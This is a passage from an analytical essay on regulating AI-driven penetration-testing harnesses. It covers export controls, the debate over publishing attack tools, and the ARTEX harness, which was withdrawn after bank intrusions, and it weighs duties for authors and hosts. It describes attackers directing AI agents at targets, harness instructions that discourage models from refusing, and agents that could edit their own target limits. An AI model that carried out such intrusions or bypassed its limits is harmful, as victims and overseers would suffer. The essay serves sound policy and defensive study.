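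The practical reason for this exemption is that a government gains little by refusing to license an export to a customer who can download the same program. The United States also has a constitutional reason, which dates from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal authorities spent years investigating whether Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had exported munitions without a licence.

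Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no guarantee of prompt review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the larger panel never ruled.

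Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. A lower court upheld the rules because it considered source code mainly functional. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court also held that the government may consider what the code does when it runs, but would have to show that a restriction served an important interest and did not limit speech more than necessary.

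*Junger* is the safer authority for a harness author, because the *Bernstein* opinion no longer stands. Gatehand's code would probably count as speech, and its plain-English instructions to the model are even easier to recognise as speech. But those instructions also cause a machine to attack a computer without any person reading them first, so a court could accept some regulation of Gatehand's effects. A law that requires permission before publishing would be much harder to defend than one that punishes people for intentionally supplying tools to criminals. These cases do not bind European courts, where an author would have to rely on other protections for free expression.

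### Is a harness specially designed for intrusion?

Gatehand's author would start with the control list to find out whether the tool needed an export licence. BIS explains that a penetration-testing tool is on the list if it is specially designed to launch exploits or other malicious code that meets the definition of intrusion software. The list does not include port scanners, which list the services a machine offers, or vulnerability scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them.

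Gatehand goes further than a scanner because it tries passwords and runs commands. But guessing a password on a login page does not hide anything from an antivirus program or defeat the kind of protection the definition covers, which concerns the safe running of code. As described so far, Gatehand is probably not on the list. This would change if the author added a module that created hidden programs, planted them on the bank's machines and sent them orders, because that module would be designed for the command and control of intrusion software.

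The list takes less account of what the model can do. Its definition of controlled software is written for dangerous functions that a developer builds in advance, but a capable model can create one during the attack. Suppose the model connected to the basic version of Gatehand writes a new exploit and launches it with the ordinary command tool. Gatehand has then delivered intrusion software, but nobody specially designed the command tool for that delivery, since it can just as easily copy a file or restart a server. In Amazon's Cairn case, agents found and used an apparently new flaw, which shows how much they can achieve with general tools.

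General assistants fit the definition even less. Nous Research did not specially design Hermes Agent for intrusion, although the user in Zhuhai added attack skills to it. Those skills might count as controlled technology if they were detailed instructions for writing malicious code that avoids detection, but ordinary advice on finding vulnerable systems probably would not.

The two-step design can also produce odd results, because BIS leaves a program off the list if it meets the definition of intrusion software, even if it also controls other intrusion software. An agent that hid on a victim's machine and directed other malicious programs from there might therefore be uncontrolled, while a harness that directed the same programs from the attacker's machine might need a licence.

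### Does publication take it outside control?

In most cases, publishing software's code takes it outside the American rules on intrusion software. The free edition of Gatehand would be outside them even with the module for planting hidden programs, because its author has put the code on a public website under a licence that lets anyone copy and share it. Encryption software has its own publication rules, and a few authors must notify the government first, but notification is a much lighter duty than applying for an export licence.

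A private fork does not have the protection that published code has. The attackers whom Unit 42 tracked had added their own skills to Cairn, and a version they kept private would not count as published merely because the original was. If they had been in the United States and had sent a controlled version to a partner abroad, they could have needed a licence. The paid edition of Gatehand would also need to be checked against the controls if its seller kept the code secret.

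This can discourage authors from restricting access, because keeping a tool away from thieves can take more legal work than posting it for everybody. Suppose the author worries about the new module and sends it only to testers whose identity and contracts they have checked. The module is then no longer available to everyone, so the author may have to follow export rules that would not have applied to an open release. Some access restrictions don't have this effect. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), for example, still treats a library as open to the public if it controls entry to prevent theft. By analogy, requiring a free account to download Gatehand might not matter, but choosing who may have an account probably would.

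The public-domain exemption is slightly less certain to apply under Article 5 of the EU regulation, because the exemption is part of the control list and Article 5 covers products that are not on the list. An authority might argue that this catch-all control extends to published surveillance software. It would still have to show that covert surveillance was the software's main purpose, and an author with no information about individual users would rarely have the positive knowledge that triggers the duty to report.

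### Could a licence work without a known recipient?

If lawmakers removed the exemption for published code, Gatehand's author would still struggle to fill in a licence application. A licensing officer needs to know who will receive the product, in which country and for what purpose, and someone who offers a free download knows none of this. The only licence that would fit is one that covers everybody, including thieves. If the government refused that licence, it would in effect ban publication, which would raise the problem in *Bernstein*. It could grant the licence, but only without having checked any recipient, destination or purpose.

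The American condition about unauthorised use does not solve this problem. BIS defines "reason to know" by its ordinary standard of knowledge, which includes being aware that something is highly probable. After the bank reports the theft, Gatehand's author knows that at least one user is a criminal but not which one. A company with a paid edition could stop supplying a customer who admitted that a target had not agreed to a test. The volunteer has no customer to refuse, and the free edition does not rely on the licence exception.

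Requiring accounts and identity checks would identify a recipient for an export licence, but it would conflict with open-source licensing, which lets an approved user give a copy to someone else. The author could switch to a licence that prohibits this, but someone could still give a false name or steal a copy.

Export law would not cover many users even if the checks worked. Supplying the software to a thief in the author's own country is not an export, and most transfers of dual-use products within the EU need no licence. BIS explains that a tester who runs software from a server in the United States for a client abroad is not exporting it. A company could therefore run a controlled version of Gatehand on its American servers and sell the service to foreign customers without exporting the software.

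### Which lessons apply to harnesses

In June 2026, the European Commission (2026) launched an overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation and announced a public consultation for July. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to require more thorough checks by exporters and more detailed public reporting. Those changes could make it harder to sell spyware to abusive governments, but a free harness would still have no known buyer.

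A control on all software that lets an AI model run commands on another computer would cover Gatehand, but also assistants like OpenClaw and the agents that administrators use to repair servers. A narrower control on software designed for break-ins would still cover the tools that the bank's security team uses. The Wassenaar members took about three years to correct their wording after Bratus and colleagues had explained what it covered. Developers can change a harness in an afternoon, so a list of its technical features could be out of date before governments agreed on it. Lawmakers would do better to consult testers before settling a definition, and to include exemptions from the start for activities such as reporting flaws.

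The lessons from controlling sales also apply to harnesses, but mainly to those sold by companies. Spyware vendors typically negotiate with a few government customers and keep supporting the product after the sale. A licensing authority can therefore investigate the buyer, and the vendor can end the relationship. A company that sells a harness to testing firms is in a similar position. A volunteer who publishes one has no comparable relationship with its users, and Cairn's busiest attacker needed no help from the tool's author.

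Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that campaigners wanted governments to take responsibility for sales to repressive states, and that nobody designed the controls to stop thieves from downloading free tools. A licensing rule lets officials refuse a sale and lets prosecutors charge a company that evades the rule. On this view, the Bulgarian exports show weak enforcement, not a bad law. The exemption for published code was also deliberate, and it kept the controls from obstructing research that benefits everyone. Whether publishing attack tools helps defenders more than attackers is a separate dispute.

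This reply is convincing for companies like FinFisher, which sold expensive products to governments. It is less convincing as support for controlling free harnesses, because a rule that depends on refusing particular buyers has little effect when there are none. Defenders could still argue for requiring export licences for the most dangerous paid editions, even if free ones remain available, because a paid edition may include better attack modules and expert support. That argument depends on how much the paid edition adds. If a strong model can do nearly as well in a free harness, the seller would lose a customer when the licence is refused, but the refusal would do little to protect that customer's targets.

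## The dispute over publishing attack tools, and what happened when ARTEX was withdrawn

Export rules mostly don't restrict published code, and criminal law mostly doesn't punish honest authors, so people who write free attack tools have largely decided for themselves what to release. Security professionals have argued about those decisions for more than 30 years, and much of the argument is over whether free tools help attackers or defenders more. A recent case in the dispute is ARTEX, an open-source harness for penetration testing, which its author withdrew in October 2026 after a thief had used it against South Korean banks.

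### From SATAN to Metasploit

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Users could point it at anybody's network, although it did not break in. Newspapers predicted a wave of attacks that did not come, and Farmer parted ways with his employer, Silicon Graphics, over the release.

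Administrators did not rush to repair their systems either. In late 1996, Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, without breaking into any of them. About two-thirds had potentially serious weaknesses, roughly twice the rate in a random sample. A free tool for finding such weaknesses had been available for a year and a half, but most of the sites' owners had evidently not used it or not acted on the results.

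Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, went further than SATAN because it could exploit weaknesses. It collected exploits in one program and let the user combine them with code to run on the target afterwards. Before that, a tester often had to find an exploit on the internet, repair it and check it for hidden malicious code. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and has kept a free edition alongside its paid ones.

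Later tools helped intruders who were already inside a network. In October 2018, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published a joint report on five publicly available tools that attackers were using around the world. Researchers had published two of them, Mimikatz and PowerShell Empire, to expose weaknesses in Windows. Empire's developers stopped working on it in 2019, but the company BC Security then forked the code and continued developing it.

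The argument flared up again in 2019 and 2020, mostly on Twitter and in blog posts. Critics such as Andrew Thompson, who then worked at the security company FireEye, objected to releasing finished attack tools without restriction, though they did not want to abolish the tools. Many tool developers replied that restriction would hurt defenders and barely inconvenience attackers.

### The case for publishing

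Supporters of publication argue that defenders need realistic tests. A bank can't learn from a list of known flaws whether its staff would notice an intruder. Someone has to act like one, and free tools let a small company, a student or a charity do that without a large budget. Defenders also study the code to write rules that detect the tools.

Critics accept most of this but point out that giving testers the tools they need does not require making those tools public. An author could share Gatehand privately with security teams. But someone would have to decide who qualifies, and an established testing firm could prove itself much more easily than a student or a hospital administrator in a poor country. Vetting would therefore exclude some of the people who would benefit most from a free tool.

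Another premise is that attackers have tools anyway. This is true of intelligence services and the best-organised criminal groups, which can write or buy their own. But a less skilled attacker, such as a teenager, may gain a great deal from a tool that adds nothing to an intelligence service's abilities. Even skilled groups save money by using free code, and they are harder to identify when many other people use the same program.

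The last premise is that secrecy fails, because other people rediscover a flaw and companies often ignore a warning until someone demonstrates the flaw. In 2011, for example, Benjamin Delpy told Microsoft that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form an intruder could recover. Microsoft did not treat this as a serious flaw, because the intruder would already need control of the machine. Delpy published Mimikatz, a tool that recovers the passwords, and in 2013 Microsoft added protections to Windows 8.1. Attackers also adopted Mimikatz, and it was part of NotPetya, the malicious program that caused billions of dollars of damage to companies worldwide in 2017.

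The Mimikatz case supports publishing a tool that demonstrates a flaw a company can fix. It offers less support for publishing Gatehand, which doesn't demonstrate a particular flaw but looks for whatever the target's owner has neglected, such as a weak password or an old program. No single company can fix those weaknesses for everyone, so Gatehand's author can't expect publication to force a fix, as Delpy's release of Mimikatz did. The case for publishing Gatehand therefore depends mainly on its value to testers.

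### The case against publishing

The critics' main premise is that free tools save attackers money and reduce the skill they need. Someone who downloads a finished tool does not have to spend months writing and debugging one. The usual reply is that defenders save just as much, and that a popular tool is easier to catch because security vendors update their products to recognise it. The argument about detection is strongest when attackers use the tool unchanged. Open-source code is easy to modify, and an attacker who changes the recognisable parts can keep most of the savings.

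Critics also argue that defenders adapt slowly. Attackers and defenders get a new tool on the same day, but an attacker can use it that evening, while a hospital may need months to install an update or may have no security staff. The attacker also needs only a few organisations to be late. Farmer's survey supports the premise that defenders are slow, but supporters of publication argue that organisations delay because nobody has shown them the danger, and that a public tool makes the danger harder to ignore.

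Some authors narrow this gap by publishing detection rules with a tool or by warning security companies before its release. This helps organisations that buy security products and keep them up to date, but does little for a hospital with no security staff.

The two sides can agree on nearly all these facts and still disagree about a particular tool, because they differ on how many attackers needed it and how many defenders it will make safer.

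### What Intezer found

In 2020, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer tried to measure attackers' use of free tools. He collected 129 open-source offensive tools and looked for their code in malicious programs and for their names in published investigations. He then mapped the tools to the groups that had used them and found that both ordinary criminals and government-backed groups used free tools widely, especially code for hiding one program inside another and programs for controlling a victim's computer remotely.

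Free tools for stealing saved passwords were less popular than other kinds, which Litvak attributed to better products on the criminal market. This supports the premise that attackers have tools anyway, but only for this kind of tool. Attackers also seldom adopted tools that required deep understanding, even when those tools would clearly have helped them. Litvak therefore suggested that tool authors could make published attack tools more complicated, or give them unusual default values that defenders could recognise.

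The study weakens the claim that publication makes no difference to serious attackers, since groups able to write their own code chose free code instead. It can't show how many attacks would have failed without that code. The method probably also makes free tools look more common than they are, because researchers can recognise code they have already read but may miss private tools. Litvak counted only attackers, so the map doesn't show how many defenders the same 129 tools had helped.

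### What the seller of Cobalt Strike could do

Selling a tool rather than giving it away lets its author check buyers first. Fortra does this before it sells licences for Cobalt Strike, a program for imitating an intruder who has already entered a network. Criminals still obtained copies, removed the licence checks and passed these "cracked" versions around.

In March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers that were running cracked copies. Microsoft had linked the types of ransomware associated with those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency told service providers in 27 countries about 690 internet addresses connected with unlicensed copies. By the end of the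 week, the providers had taken down 593 of them, or 86%.

In March 2025, Fortra, the vendor of Cobalt Strike, reported that the number of unauthorised copies it could observe had fallen by 80% in two years. This is the best evidence that anyone has reduced the criminal use of an attack tool after unauthorised copies had spread, but the figure is the vendor's own. A criminal who loses a server can rent another. Some attackers had also moved to other tools, including Sliver, which is free and open source, so a fall in the use of Cobalt Strike does not imply an equal fall in attacks.

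Vetting helped even though criminals still obtained the program. Because Fortra knows who its customers are, it can refuse a suspicious buyer, investigate whose copy has leaked and stop supplying updates. Most importantly, a criminal with a cracked copy has no licence, so Fortra could sue over copyright without proving what each user had done with the program.

Gatehand's author has none of these means. The author has no customers to vet and cannot use copyright against misuse, because the Apache licence gives the thief the same rights to the tool as the bank. A volunteer also has no income from the tool to pay for lawyers or for staff to search the internet for misuse.

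### ARTEX from release to withdrawal

A developer who uses the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents. Like Gatehand, it comes without a model. Its documentation cited Cairn as a design influence. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. Autumn-27 already had a popular program for cataloguing an organisation's computers, which fits the developer's description of ARTEX as a security testing tool.

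Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The case that made it notorious began in late September, when someone started stealing customer data from South Korean financial companies. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) connected the thefts to servers the attacker had left publicly visible. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break in. The attacker also used Anthropic's Claude, asking it for help finding Telegram groups where stolen Korean data was for sale.

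Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank one affecting 40,000. The FBI later put the campaign's total at about 67,000, so those two banks would account for nearly all of it. The frequently repeated figure of nine banks counts those that had disclosed being targets of cyberattacks since late September or that local media had named as targets, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), a Reuters story. It does not mean that an attacker broke into nine banks with ARTEX, and CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations the campaign affected.

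The attacker's identity is also less certain than some headlines implied. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one of the attacker's sessions with Claude, it found personal details that it thought were probably the attacker's own. Reuters reported that the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China, but *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link.

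CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The next day, Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX would become closed source, with no more public versions or support. In the announcement, Autumn-27 described ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and authorised testing of an organisation's own systems, opposed any illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it. The project's page disappeared from GitHub around the same time, roughly ten and a half weeks after the release.

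It is not clear whether Autumn-27 deleted the code or only made it private. GitHub shows visitors the same error page in both cases, and a developer who makes a project closed source might well keep working on it privately. The difference matters little to people who already had a copy of ARTEX, because Autumn-27 cannot revoke their licence, the AGPL, as long as they keep to its conditions, such as sharing the source code of any modified version they distribute.

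### What happened to the copies

Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop attackers who already had copies. Microsoft tracks a group it calls Storm-0940, active since 2021, which it considers aligned with the Chinese government. According to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), the group used ARTEX to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, whose software businesses use to manage their computers. Stolen credentials for ConnectWise's backup service provided a way into its customers' accounts, and the FBI reports attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of them. On 11 October, three days after the withdrawal, Microsoft recorded over 111,000 failed logins.

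Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access at what Microsoft described as "many organizations" (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). In several cases, it did so less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate spying campaign that used the same harness. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that Amazon found other groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups then used the stolen accounts to pay for the models that searched for more credentials. This gives tool authors and model suppliers reason to doubt that the cost of running a model will limit a thief.

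On 13 November, the FBI warned in an alert that ARTEX was still spreading through forks, local variations, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert's main text. The FBI did not name the seller of ARTEX PRO in the alert or indicate that Autumn-27 was behind it. Targets had included banks, governments, hospitals, law firms and chip makers.

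Other people had made the harness easier to obtain or harder to recognise. One fork on GitHub is advertised as still maintained, and another is an English translation of the project. ReversingLabs, which checks software for tampering, sorted 184 samples of ARTEX into 11 families of forks. Some had new names, and some disguised their control panels as harmless web pages.

For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), a journalist at 404 Media also asked several people who were distributing ARTEX why they continued. The title of another article, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), is itself a refusal. That the code is already everywhere is a stronger defence for one redistributor than for all of them together. If ten people offer the same program, any one of them can truthfully say that removing their copy would change almost nothing. But if all ten keep their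 copies for that reason, the program stays easy to find partly because of their decisions.

The redistributors' position also differs from Autumn-27's in July, when the tool was new and its uses were uncertain. By November, anyone who posted a copy could have read about the stolen bank data, and that might matter under a criminal law where liability depends on what a supplier believes.

Some claims about ARTEX went beyond the evidence. The FBI's alert coincided with a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, and on 17 November the National Security Agency confirmed that some of its internal systems had been disrupted during planned maintenance. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of these failures to ARTEX. The FBI followed up on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*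 (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. That notice concerns attacks on government and law enforcement bodies using ARTEX and other harnesses, but names no victims. A link between ARTEX and a breach at an American intelligence agency therefore remains unconfirmed.

### What the withdrawal achieved

Autumn-27 stopped supplying ARTEX, which has some value regardless of what other people did. The author no longer fixes its faults or adds features for attackers. Someone who had only heard of ARTEX could no longer download it from the original page and had to choose among copies from strangers.

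A ready-made package of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, contained a hidden back door that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Users downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and in early November 62 ARTEX installations visible on the internet were running it, according to a Cloud Security Alliance research note described by YAC News. Nobody had publicly reported that an outsider had used the back door. It put thieves and lawful testers alike at risk, and a tester who installed the package could have exposed a client's secrets. Without an official version, it is harder to check whether a copy is genuine.

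The number of ARTEX control panels on the internet did not fall. In early November, Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reported that the internet-scanning company Censys had found 1,465 computers with exposed panels, and the FBI soon cited more than 1,600. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News article, reports 8,427 panels, but that count includes every panel that a crawl of the internet found between 1 June and 24 November, even those that had since disappeared, so it does not estimate how many were online at once.

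Of those 8,427 panels, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal, so removing the original page did not stop ARTEX from spreading. Roughly 11 new panels appeared each day between the release and the withdrawal, and roughly 160 a day in the following seven weeks.

We still can't tell from the figures whether the withdrawal reduced misuse, increased it or had no effect. ARTEX was ten weeks old and growing, and might have grown faster if Autumn-27 had kept improving it. The withdrawal also came a day after CrowdStrike's report, when newspapers around the world were explaining what ARTEX could do. That publicity may have attracted thousands of users who would have come with or without the original page. News that an author had withdrawn a dangerous tool may also have made some people curious.

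Security researchers and lawful testers also run ARTEX, and they had new reasons to study it in October, so a panel does not necessarily belong to an attacker. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies were used alongside other malicious tools. But a testing firm's computer would also contain other attack tools, so that tenth may include some lawful users. As with Cairn, the counts also leave out hidden panels.

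To measure the effect of the withdrawal, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. They could approximate this by following a similar harness that received the same publicity but stayed online, and counting its users in the same way. Even then, people who could no longer find ARTEX might have switched to the other harness, which would distort the comparison. Google has reported that hackers use several harnesses of this kind, so a fall in attacks using one would be good news only if attacks using the others did not rise by as much.

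The case does show how quickly an author loses control of a published tool. Autumn-27 acted within a day of CrowdStrike's report, which is about as fast as anyone could expect of an individual, but attackers had been using ARTEX since August. An author can do much more to limit misuse before publication than afterwards. Releasing Gatehand without its most dangerous module, for example, would at least force a thief to write that part. Empire's authors could not retire their tool either, which suggests that the problem is not specific to AI.

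### Does the harness replace the skilled user?

Participants in the older debate assumed that a tool needed a skilled user. Metasploit could launch an exploit, but its user had to choose the right one, work out why it had failed and decide what to do after getting into a machine. Litvak found that attackers avoided complicated tools, which suggests that the need for skill limited the damage a published tool could do. A harness may remove that limit, because the model can read the instructions, interpret the error messages and choose the next step.

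The FBI accepted this argument in its November alert, warning that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. After investigating the Hermes Agent user in Zhuhai, Unit 42 similarly concluded that the technical barrier to attacks with AI is low and still falling, as UT Austin reports. In *its not personal its just business*, Cisco Talos, another group of security researchers, is more cautious. It accepts that AI can let less skilled attackers do things they could not do before, but argues that AI still needs skilled instruction and supervision. A beginner may not notice when an agent makes a mistake or invents a result.

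The known ARTEX attacks don't settle this disagreement. Storm-0940 had years of experience before ARTEX existed, so its successes show that a harness makes skilled attackers faster. The person who attacked the South Korean banks is more likely to have been unskilled. They broke into several organisations within about two weeks and left the working files open to investigators. But someone careless about their own security may still know how to attack a bank, and this attacker had written detailed instructions for Claude on how to carry out the tests. CrowdStrike emphasised the number of intrusions in a short time, not any lack of skill. The evidence is therefore strong that harnesses save time, but only suggestive that they replace skill.

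Saving time alone changes parts of the old argument. If an intruder can gain privileged access in under three hours, a security team that meets the next morning will be too late. During the ConnectWise attack, Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. In its December notice, the FBI advises organisations to have their systems cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. Large companies can probably do this, but smaller ones may struggle, and an attacker whose time costs almost nothing has less reason to pass them over.

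The premise that attackers have tools anyway has also become less convincing when applied to the least skilled people. In 2005, a would-be thief who downloaded Metasploit still had a lot to learn. If the FBI is right, the same person could now get much of that knowledge by connecting a model to a free harness, so publishing attack tools could create new attackers as well as help existing ones.

But harnesses also strengthen the case for publication. In its notice, the FBI points out that traditional penetration tests are only occasional and measure an organisation's resistance to attackers working at human speed. It recommends automated testing, so that defenders can find weak points before an automated attacker does. ARTEX was supposedly built for this kind of work, though the FBI does not recommend it or any other particular tool. An organisation could follow the advice with a commercial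 product whose seller vets customers, but a hospital that can't afford one would need a free tool.

Better models also complicate the critics' case, because recent ones seem to need less help from a harness, at least on programming tests. If the same were true of break-ins, an attacker could have a model write a passable harness in an afternoon, and withholding Gatehand would protect very few people. Nobody has published a comparison that shows how much ARTEX adds to a strong model's attacks. Storm-0940's choice of a free harness suggests that the harness was useful, though perhaps only because it was convenient.

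Litvak's advice to make published tools complicated has probably aged worst. A difficult manual might have deterred an attacker in 2020, but an agent can now read it for them. Complexity would now hinder a student who wants to understand how the tool works more than an attacker who only wants to use it. His suggestion of recognisable default values holds up better, because an attacker in a hurry may leave them unchanged. According to the FBI's notice, some ARTEX attacks carry the tool's name in their network traffic, which a defender can search for. Attackers may alter these traces, as the notice warns, and a model can help them do it.

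## Where duties could be placed: author, host, model supplier or user

Once other people had copied ARTEX, its author could do little about misuse. The site hosting a harness's code, the model supplier and the user can still affect what happens after publication, so lawmakers could place duties on any of them as well as on the author. For each, it matters whether the duty still works after someone copies and changes the code, who bears the cost, and whether it reduces the risk from the user, the harness's design or the model.

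### What an author could build in

The cases of 2026 suggest six duties for someone like Gatehand's author: safe default settings, a login for the control panel, limits on what the agent can target, a log of its actions, a contact for reports of misuse, and no standing instructions that discourage the model from refusing. Most of these help honest users, who have no reason to remove them. They do little to stop a thief, who can delete them or download a fork without them.

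OpenClaw shows how much default settings matter to honest users. According to *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an OpenClaw agent has all the access of the account that installed it unless the user isolates it. That includes the keys and login tokens that OpenClaw stores. Once connected to a shared channel on a service such as Slack, the agent may follow instructions from anyone there. The author can change such a default once for everybody, whereas each user has to discover the problem before fixing it.

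Limits on targets can protect honest users or try to stop dishonest ones, depending on who sets them. Suppose Gatehand asks its user for a list of permitted addresses and checks every login attempt against it. The bank's team enters its 12 machines. When the agent finds a password for the payment supplier's server, Gatehand blocks the login, and the team avoids an unauthorised break-in. The list wouldn't stop a thief, who would enter the bank's address. If the author instead wrote a list of forbidden targets into the code, such as banks and hospitals, the list would obstruct testers a bank had hired, and a thief would delete it.

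Even an honest user's list works only if the agent can't bypass it, and an agent that can run any command could edit the file that contains the list. IMDA therefore recommends putting safeguards such as the off switch, the limits on outgoing connections and the logging in a separate layer that the agent cannot change. Gatehand could send all traffic through another program that blocks unlisted addresses, although an agent inside one of the bank's machines might still reach the supplier from that machine. A volunteer would find this setup much harder to build than a login.

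The bank's team can use a log to show what the agent did, for example if a server crashes during the test. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so a user who notices a problem the next morning may have lost the evidence. The author could easily have the log saved somewhere permanent, but a thief's log would still be on the thief's own computer. The author could make Gatehand send all logs to a central server, but that server would then hold details of the security weaknesses of every honest tester's clients, and anyone could remove the connection in a fork.

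Tool authors could also provide a contact address with little effort. GitHub recommends, but does not require, that people who post potentially harmful research code describe the danger and say where to report abuse. If a hospital reported an attack, Gatehand's author couldn't switch off the attacker's copy but could explain which traces the harness leaves in network traffic. In Britain, however, the report might become evidence that the author believed further criminal use was likely. A duty to accept reports would therefore work better if the law protected authors who responded to them helpfully.

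The duty not to discourage refusals is different because it is aimed mainly at dishonest users. An attacker needs only a minute to write an instruction that discourages refusals, so removing it from the defaults would hinder only attackers who don't change them. Honest testers would get a few more refusals, which they could often avoid by describing their contract to the model. The benefit and the burden would therefore both be small. Lawmakers would also struggle to define the forbidden instruction, since "you have permission to test these machines" is true for only some users.

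A law could go further and require authors to withdraw a harness after serious misuse. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a security company, discontinued the open version of its harness in November, but independent forks remained available. A duty to withdraw would therefore have the same limits as ARTEX's voluntary withdrawal.

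### GitHub's rules on dual-use code

A host can do more about forks than an author can, because many forks are on the host's own servers. People have long argued about whether GitHub should intervene, and its current rules came from a dispute in March 2021.

The security researcher Nguyen Jang published a program on GitHub that combined two flaws to break into Microsoft Exchange, which many organisations use for email. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours, according to VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were already exploiting Exchange, and analysts feared that ordinary criminals would follow. GitHub said the program broke its rule against "active" exploits, CyberScoop reports, while Nguyen argued that publishing it would prompt organisations to install the fixes.

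Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) notes that the program remained available on other sites, including GitHub's competitor GitLab. The security company Tenable argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal had kept defenders from analysing the program while attackers continued to break into servers. These two criticisms conflict, because if attackers could easily find the code elsewhere, so could defenders. The removal probably caused both groups some inconvenience.

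GitHub then consulted its users and announced new rules in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). GitHub now expressly allows dual-use security code, assumes that people post it with good intentions, and lets them appeal if it restricts their work. It still forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause "technical harm", which it defines as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss.

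Under these rules, GitHub would almost certainly host Gatehand and probably keep hosting it after the bank's report. GitHub may restrict dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an ongoing attack that uses the site to deliver malicious code. A thief who downloads Gatehand once and runs it elsewhere is not using GitHub in that way. Copying the bank's records also may not count as data loss, because the bank still has the originals.

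If GitHub did act, it would usually require visitors to sign in before they could see the code, and would remove the code only as a last resort. Requiring a login can interrupt malicious programs that download code automatically, but a thief can still open an account. GitHub also makes restrictions temporary where it can, and does not try to purge every copy of a dual-use program permanently. It is less tolerant on npm, a service for installing packages of code, because it considers npm a place for running software rather than for research. An author might therefore be able to keep a harness on GitHub but not on npm.

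GitHub does not appear to have removed an attack harness on its own initiative in the autumn of 2026. The publishers of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew those tools themselves. According to Cox, Google's researchers had named CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and the harness PentAGI as tools that hackers were using. GitHub's apparent inaction is consistent with its rules, which are designed to interrupt attacks that run through the site and barely cover tools that people download and use elsewhere.

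### How far a host can reach copies

Copyright cases show that GitHub can act against forks in large numbers. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a complaint about four files in a program that unlocks paid features of an app for video game players. GitHub applied the complaint to every project in the fork network, more than 100,000 in all. The original project stayed online without the four files. In November 2026, a complaint from the games company Take-Two covered a network of 3,007 projects linked to an unofficial attempt to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026).

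Gatehand's author could not use this procedure, because the Apache licence permits the forks. Lawmakers could create a similar one for dangerous harnesses, in which an authority names a program and the host disables the program's whole fork network. It would miss copies on other sites and on people's own computers, and probably copies uploaded as new projects under other names. It would also remove honest testers' forks, including any with better safeguards than the original. A mistaken notice could affect thousands of people, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

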